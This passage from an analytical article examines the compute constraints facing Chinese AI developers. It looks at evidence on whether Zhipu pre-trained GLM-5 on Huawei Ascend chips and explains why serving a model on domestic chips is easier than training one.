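Even if every technical problem were solved, Chinese developers would still need more computing power. MiniMax, one of Zhipu's main rivals, launched its M4 language model in early December. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it.

MiniMax tried to get more from the computing power it had. It used a form of sparse attention in which only about 0.2 per cent of the data enters the calculation, and Yan said M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months. Such gains can partly make up for a shortage of computing power. But competitors with more chips can adopt the same methods, so MiniMax may not gain on them for long.

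Yan's remark shows that a leading Chinese developer couldn't train the model it wanted with whatever mix of chips it could buy or rent. It doesn't show that Ascend is unsuitable for training, because Yan didn't blame Chinese chips and the shortage could include Nvidia's. Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Shen that reliance on domestic suppliers may keep Chinese laboratories from developing "as quickly and efficiently" as American ones, although he thought it "quite rare worldwide" for a country to build the entire supply chain.

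### What did Zhipu train GLM-5 on?

Zhipu's later models should be a good test of how useful GLM-Image's training was. If the company had found Ascend satisfactory, it might have used the chips for GLM-5, which it released only four weeks later. The evidence doesn't support the several accounts that say it did.

Hugging Face credits Reuters with the claim that the model was trained entirely on Ascend chips, but the Reuters story from the day of the release, 11 February, doesn't say that. It cites Zhipu's statement that the company developed the model "using domestically manufactured chips for inference", and names Huawei, Moore Threads, Cambricon and Kunlunxin as suppliers. The wording is awkward, and a reader could easily miss "for inference". The story also doesn't mention MindSpore, which Zhipu had named in the GLM-Image announcement a month earlier. The claim may have come from someone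 combining the two announcements.

Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5: from Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026), describes the model as adapted to seven Chinese chip platforms, from the four suppliers in the Reuters story plus Hygon, MetaX and Enflame. The adaptation covers kernels (the small programs that run on a chip) and inference frameworks, which is consistent with Zhipu's statement to the press. It would be strange to pre-train one model on seven incompatible kinds of chip, but a company might well want to serve it from all of them.

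*China's GLM-5 Matches Frontier Models on Key Benchmarks Using Zero Nvidia Chips* (2026), an article on a site about AI tools, goes further, saying that Zhipu used 100,000 Ascend 910Bs. That number is too large for the job. At 30 per cent utilisation, that many chips would have finished the pre-training in a week, while 8,192 could have done it in 12 weeks. Zhipu would also have had good reason to announce the largest known training run on Chinese chips, as it did the much smaller one for GLM-Image.

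Zhipu most likely pre-trained GLM-5 mainly on Nvidia chips, though it hasn't said so. Shen still knew of no top Chinese model pre-trained on domestic chips in June, four months after GLM-5's release. The new American rule on remote access may delay GLM-5.5, which also suggests that Zhipu relies on Nvidia, since the rule would matter much less if Zhipu could train its flagship models on Ascend chips in China.

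### Serving a model is an easier test

Zhipu has made much wider use of Chinese chips for inference. In August it activated more than 50,000 of them to meet customers' demand, according to TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026). Two weeks later it released GLM-5.3-Flash, which accepts text, images and video. The model has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion of them for each token, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). Some of the newly activated chips probably run this model, but Zhipu has other models to run too, and TechNode doesn't say how Zhipu divides the chips among them.

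A training run on 50,000 chips, a cluster the size of Meituan's, would need all of them to work in step, but a company serving a model to customers can divide them into independent groups. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3-Flash takes up 320 gigabytes, so it fits in one server with eight 64-gigabyte chips. Zhipu could therefore run 6,250 separate copies of the model on 50,000 such chips. If a chip failed, one copy would stop, and the software could send its customers' requests to another. The servers could be in different cities and use chips from different makers.

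Inference also needs much less memory than training and about a third of the arithmetic per token. Chips that are too slow or too poorly connected for training a large model can therefore still be good enough to run one for customers.

The number of chips may no longer be Zhipu's main obstacle to training on domestic hardware. If the August chips are about as fast as 910Bs, then at 30 per cent utilisation they could repeat the trillion-token pre-training of GLM-Image's generator in under three hours and GLM-5's pre-training in two weeks. But Zhipu would have to take the chips away from paying customers, connect them with a much faster network and adapt its training software to them. If the chips come from several makers, it might be able to use only some of them.
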